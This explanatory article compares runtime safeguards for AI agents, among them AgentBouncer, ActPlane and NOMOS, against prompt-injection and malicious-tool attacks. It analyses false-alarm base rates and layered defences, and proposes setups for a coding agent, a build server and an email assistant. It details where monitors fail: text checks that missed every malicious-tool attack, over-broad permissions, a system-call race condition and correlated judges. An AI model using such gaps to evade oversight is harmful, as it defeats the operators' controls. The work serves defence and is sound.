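The last column is based on 85 tasks, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. AgentSentinel probably did not make the agent better at fixing bugs.

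AgentSpec's result on poisoned tests is less impressive than it looks. One of its rules blocked every command that started Python, which stopped most of the attacks but also kept the agent from testing its own work. Its rules were also written for the collection of risky programs that supplied the attack goals, so they would probably miss more attacks from elsewhere.

Text checks have the least evidence for detecting the malicious tool. Llama Guard, applied to the prompt, and Drift both let all 85 of these attacks through. AgentSpec stopped a few, but only because it had refused so much harmless work that the agent never reached the tool.

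AgentSentinel had better information but sometimes acted too late. In 24 of the 340 attacks, it killed the process only after the full harm had occurred. In 37 others, part of the harm occurred, for example when the attacker's server received an incomplete upload. The table counts those 37 as stopped. Counting them as successful attacks would raise the overall attack success rate against AgentSentinel from 34% to about 45%.

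### Why preset rules alone were not enough

Joos and Pradel also switched the model off, so that AgentBouncer refused everything outside its 60 permissions. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.24% of its tasks. The permissions did not include writing to the project, so the agent couldn't save its changes. It completed seven tasks only because the benchmark accepts a fix as text, without any change to the project's files.

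This result is weak evidence against fixed rules in general, because the researchers did not test an ordinary sandbox, such as the default one in Codex, which lets the agent write to its project. Such a sandbox should by design block the deletion of a system file or an upload to a stranger, and it doesn't need a model to do so. A model is useful when the right decision depends on the task. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for work that follows a known pattern.

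AgentBouncer let 36 attacks through. In most of them, the goal was only one step of an attack that did no clear harm by itself, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere, so the overall rate may overstate the damage. In an attack that read a configuration file and uploaded it, the model allowed the read on three of the four routes but refused the upload every time.

The other failures are more worrying. Five of 20 attempts to add malicious code to a shell start-up file succeeded because the model's input identified the file but not the content to be written. In two cases, the model had extended a permission to a whole folder, including a file it had never checked. Attacks also succeeded twice as often on the two routes that placed the attacker's text in the task description (14.12% against 7.06%), because the model treats that description as the user's wishes.

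AgentBouncer rarely disrupted harmless work. It refused something in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of calls failed. Many of the refusals concerned a system file that commands such as `ls` read to turn numeric user IDs into usernames. When these commands can't open the file, they print the IDs instead.

The researchers did not adapt the attacks to AgentBouncer, and they tested only one agent. They also had to modify AgentSpec and Drift to work with a shell, which may have put those systems at a disadvantage. AgentBouncer depends on supervised system calls, and the manual for these warns of a race condition if the supervisor lets the original call continue. The attack programs weren't written to exploit that race, so the success rates don't show whether AgentBouncer protects against it.

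### Following an effect through hidden paths

ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues, applies fixed rules in the kernel instead of asking a model during the run. A rule names a source, such as a program or a secret file, and an operation that the source must not influence, such as a deletion or a connection. It also specifies whether to warn the agent, refuse the call, or kill the process after the call. A rule can also include a condition about earlier events, such as that the tests have passed since the last edit. Each rule includes a plain-language reason, which the agent receives if it breaks the rule.

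A compiler turns the rules into compact tables for an eBPF program, which also keeps ActPlane's labels up to date. Labels accumulate, so a process that has accessed a secret stays restricted even if it later does something harmless.

To test ActPlane, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 rules from real projects and had an agent write five short work sessions for each. Two sessions obeyed the rule, though one of them looked like a violation. The other three broke it, either directly in a tool call, through a script written earlier, or inside something with an innocent name. The tested agent then had up to five more steps to react. A language model judged whether the check had intervened in violations in a way that made the agent aware of the problem, and whether it had avoided interfering with permitted work.

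| Check | Correct outcomes, of 190 | Violations handled, of 114 | Permitted sessions left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which labels data in tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

A check that never intervened would have scored 40%, so the first three did only slightly better than no check at all. They did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but caught almost none of the indirect ones. The choice of sessions favours ActPlane, since two-thirds of the violations were indirect and ActPlane can enforce all the rules tested. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 permitted sessions, 17 of them because the agent that translated the rules had made them too broad.

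The agent complied far more often when it was told why an action was refused. ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations with or without explanations, but the agent complied in 97.7% of the detected cases when it received the reason and in 31.4% when it received only a generic error. Part of this gap may come from rules that only warn, because a warning without its text does nothing. Such rules made up two thirds of the clauses in the full collection of translated rules. Still, an operator who refuses an action should say which rule it broke and what would satisfy that rule.

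Zheng and colleagues also ran 361 office and personal tasks from OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark in which completing the request involves doing something unsafe. Before each task, an agent read the request and wrote rules for it. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended in harm. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that ended safely without it. The requests often named the file or command involved, which helped the agent write the rules. It would have had no such clue about the planted lines in the developer's test.

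In some of the 28 missed cases, the harm was in a chat message or the contents of a file, which ActPlane doesn't evaluate. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service, where ActPlane's kernel hooks did not detect the effect.

ActPlane is much faster than a model. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the duration of a recorded agent session and 6.5% to the time to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. These measurements cover only runs that broke no rules.

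Both groups tested their own systems on attacks or sessions they had put together. In the guardscope test, run by other researchers, ActPlane missed every tool call, so such results may not hold in another harness.

### How many alarms are real

Nearly every test of a check contains far more attacks than an operator would meet. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which ten are harmful, and a check detects 83% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. These are Anthropic's figures for auto mode, while the ten harmful calls are an assumption:

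- real alarms: 10 × 0.83 ≈ 8
- false alarms: 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40

Only about one alarm in six is real, although the check is wrong about very few harmless calls. In general, if p is the share of calls that are harmful, d the share of harmful calls detected and f the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

When p is small, f matters far more than d. Detecting all ten harmful calls would add fewer than two real alarms. To make half the alarms real, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.08%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about intrusion detection systems and concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in their performance.

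Tests of agent detectors mostly ignore how the share of hijacked sessions affects false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper also tested several detectors. In random pairs of one hijacked and one harmless session, one detector scored the hijacked session higher about 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, that detector would raise 12.2 false alarms for every correct one. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct.

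The share of alarms that are real also depends on the kind of harmless work the agent does. At the same 2% rate, 11.7% of that detector's alarms would be real if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% if all were chosen to resemble attacks. Detectors trained on one benchmark also did no better than chance on another. Abbasi and colleagues found that much of what the detectors had learned was how each benchmark's data was produced. An operator should therefore measure false alarms on the agent's own work.

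The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. When auto mode refuses a call, the agent usually finds another way, so 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls lead to roughly 40 retries. If each alarm went to a person, that person would read five harmless cases for every harmful one and might start approving calls by habit. Weak evidence can justify a retry or saving a copy of a file, but killing a job or waking an engineer needs better evidence.

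### What a second layer adds

Suppose one layer misses 17% of harmful actions and another misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the two together miss:

0.17 × 0.10 = 1.7%

If the second layer misses only actions that the first also misses, the two together miss 10%, and the first layer adds nothing. The true figure depends on why each layer fails, and testing the layers separately doesn't show that.

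Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured joint failures on 560 harmful actions. The layers were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges:

| Pair | Missed separately | Expected if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The patterns and the judge failed on different actions, but the two judges often failed on the same ones. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Improving one layer didn't necessarily improve the combination. Extra patterns for cloud services reduced the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed.

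These figures have two limits. In an unfamiliar area that included cloud identity and software supply chains, the patterns missed 52.9% of harmful actions, so they were a weak addition to the other layer even if the two layers' mistakes were independent. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapted to the layers. An attacker who knows both layers can look for an action that both allow, even if their mistakes were independent in testing.

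Both of Yang's layers also check the text of an action, so neither could detect the harm in the developer's `pytest` command. Llama Guard on the prompt and Drift shared a similar weakness. Each missed all 85 of Joos and Pradel's malicious-tool attacks, so an operator using both would have stopped none of them. A kernel limit fails for other reasons, such as a careless setting or a kernel flaw, so it complements a text check better than a second text check would.

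False alarms also accumulate, because any layer can block an action. Two layers that each block 0.4% of harmless calls block between 0.4% and 0.8% together. In the earlier example, the first layer leaves only about two harmful calls among nearly 10,000. A second layer that detects 90% of harmful calls and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones would catch one or two more harmful calls and raise about 40 more false alarms. That can still be worthwhile if the harm is severe, but it is a reason to prefer a second layer that enforces a fixed limit over one that also estimates whether a call is harmful.

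### Three deployments

The right combination depends on what the agent can affect and on whether anyone is present to answer a question. The table suggests layers for a coding agent on the developer's laptop, a build server that runs an agent on each proposed code change, and an assistant that reads and sends email:

| | Coding agent on a laptop | Build server | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
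| Main limit | Container or microVM with only the project writable | New microVM for each job | Few tools, with rules on their arguments |
| Network | Proxy with a short list of destinations | Package registry during installation, then none | Mail and model providers only |
| Credentials | Held outside the sandbox | Absent from any job that runs proposed code | Held by the mail tool, with narrow rights |
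| Judgment by a model | For commands that affect outside services | Little | For messages that the rules can't settle |
| Before an effect is final | Developer reviews the changes | Review before merging | Outgoing mail waits |
| Main remaining risk | Planted code that she later runs herself | Harmful code that a later job runs | A harmful message to a permitted recipient |

### The coding agent on a laptop

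The developer's tasks vary too much for her to list every permitted action, but she knows which files must survive. She can therefore start with a fixed boundary by running the whole harness in a container or microVM that contains only the project. The planted lines then can't reach the file in her home directory or the cloud key.

The boundary should be in place before the harness opens the project. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one, a project's settings could define a command that Claude Code ran at startup. Anthropic fixed the flaws by postponing such steps until the user agrees, but a boundary around the harness would also contain the next flaw of this kind.

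The network proxy gives the key a second layer of protection. Inside a container, the file and network limits depend on the host's kernel, so one kernel flaw could disable both. A proxy on another machine would keep working if it were the only way out of the network. If the proxy also holds the real key, an attacker who escapes the container still won't find the key on the laptop.

A text check such as auto mode is most useful for commands that affect things outside the boundary, like pushing code or changing a cloud service. Permission prompts are a poor substitute because they are often switched off. In its August announcement, Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts off.

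A model that judges system calls, as in AgentBouncer, would add protection where what is acceptable depends on the task. At 47 seconds per task, it suits background work. It would have less to catch inside a container that already blocks the worst effects.

Isolation can interfere with an employer's security monitoring. Anthropic found that the virtual machine in Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to watch their computers. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but these don't replace live monitoring.

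The planted lines stay in the project, so the developer should also run the tests inside the container when she checks the agent's work.

### The build server

A build server does much the same work each time, so an operator can record what a normal job needs and permit only that. Uncertain verdicts are a bigger problem there because nobody is present to resolve them. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of calls at random, a job with 100 calls has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The agent can often recover, but if auto mode reaches its limit on refusals with no user present, it ends the process.

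The operator can split each job into phases, allow network access only for installing packages, and keep secrets out of every phase. Running each job in a new microVM prevents one proposed change from leaving anything behind for the next. The microVM also limits the damage from a kernel flaw, which matters because anyone who can propose a change can run code on the server.

Some rules, such as the ban on direct pushes to the main branch, belong on other machines. Publishing a release requires real credentials, so it should happen in a separate job that starts only after a person approves the change.

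That separate job is also the weak point. Joos and Pradel note that a step may look safe if it causes harm only when a later job runs the code. Even if every limit on the test job works, the agent can write a harmful line into a build file, and the publishing job then runs that line with the credentials. Reviewers should therefore treat changes to build and release files differently from other changes. The publishing job should also use a key that can only publish this one package.

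### The email assistant

Here the harm happens at the mail provider. At the kernel, a reply to a colleague and a leak to a stranger both appear as encrypted traffic to the same service, and ActPlane missed some effects of this kind. A sandbox still protects the machine, but rules about recipients and data have to apply at the mail tool or the provider.

With only a few tools and no shell, software that intercepts every tool call covers everything the assistant can do. *NOMOS* (2026), which presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, compared this approach with several others on the same AgentDojo tasks:

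| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Loss in tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | None |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | Close to none |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | Close to none |
| Removing tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 20.8 points |
| *NOMOS* | 0.0% | 8.3 points |

Warnings to the model helped least because a persuaded model could still use every tool. Removing tools was safer but too restrictive, since a harmless task may need the same tool as an attack. The system's own developers obtained the perfect score on a fixed set of 288 attack attempts, so it is more useful for comparing approaches than for predicting how well the system would stop other attacks.

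The rules can require that a recipient come from the user's request or address book, and never from the text of an incoming message. Labels on data, as in FIDES, can keep the contents of one correspondent's mail from reaching another. The provider can also enforce limits. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) examines this kind of check, in which the service decides what an exact request may do, regardless of what led the model to send it. A token that permits reading and drafting but not sending would still block sending if an attacker took over both the assistant and its harness.

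A second model that reads the same incoming mail adds less protection, because the text that misled the first may also mislead the second. Holding outgoing mail in an outbox for a few minutes, as in Kairos, is more useful. Sent mail can't be recalled, but most messages can wait while the user checks the recipient, attachments and text. To avoid prompting users so often that they approve by habit, the assistant could send routine replies to known correspondents directly and hold only messages with a new recipient, an attachment or data from another conversation.

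The remaining danger is a message that obeys every rule but makes a false statement or a promise the user never intended. It goes to a permitted colleague and contains nothing labelled secret. Recognising it requires knowledge of the user's affairs that the assistant's tools and labels don't contain.
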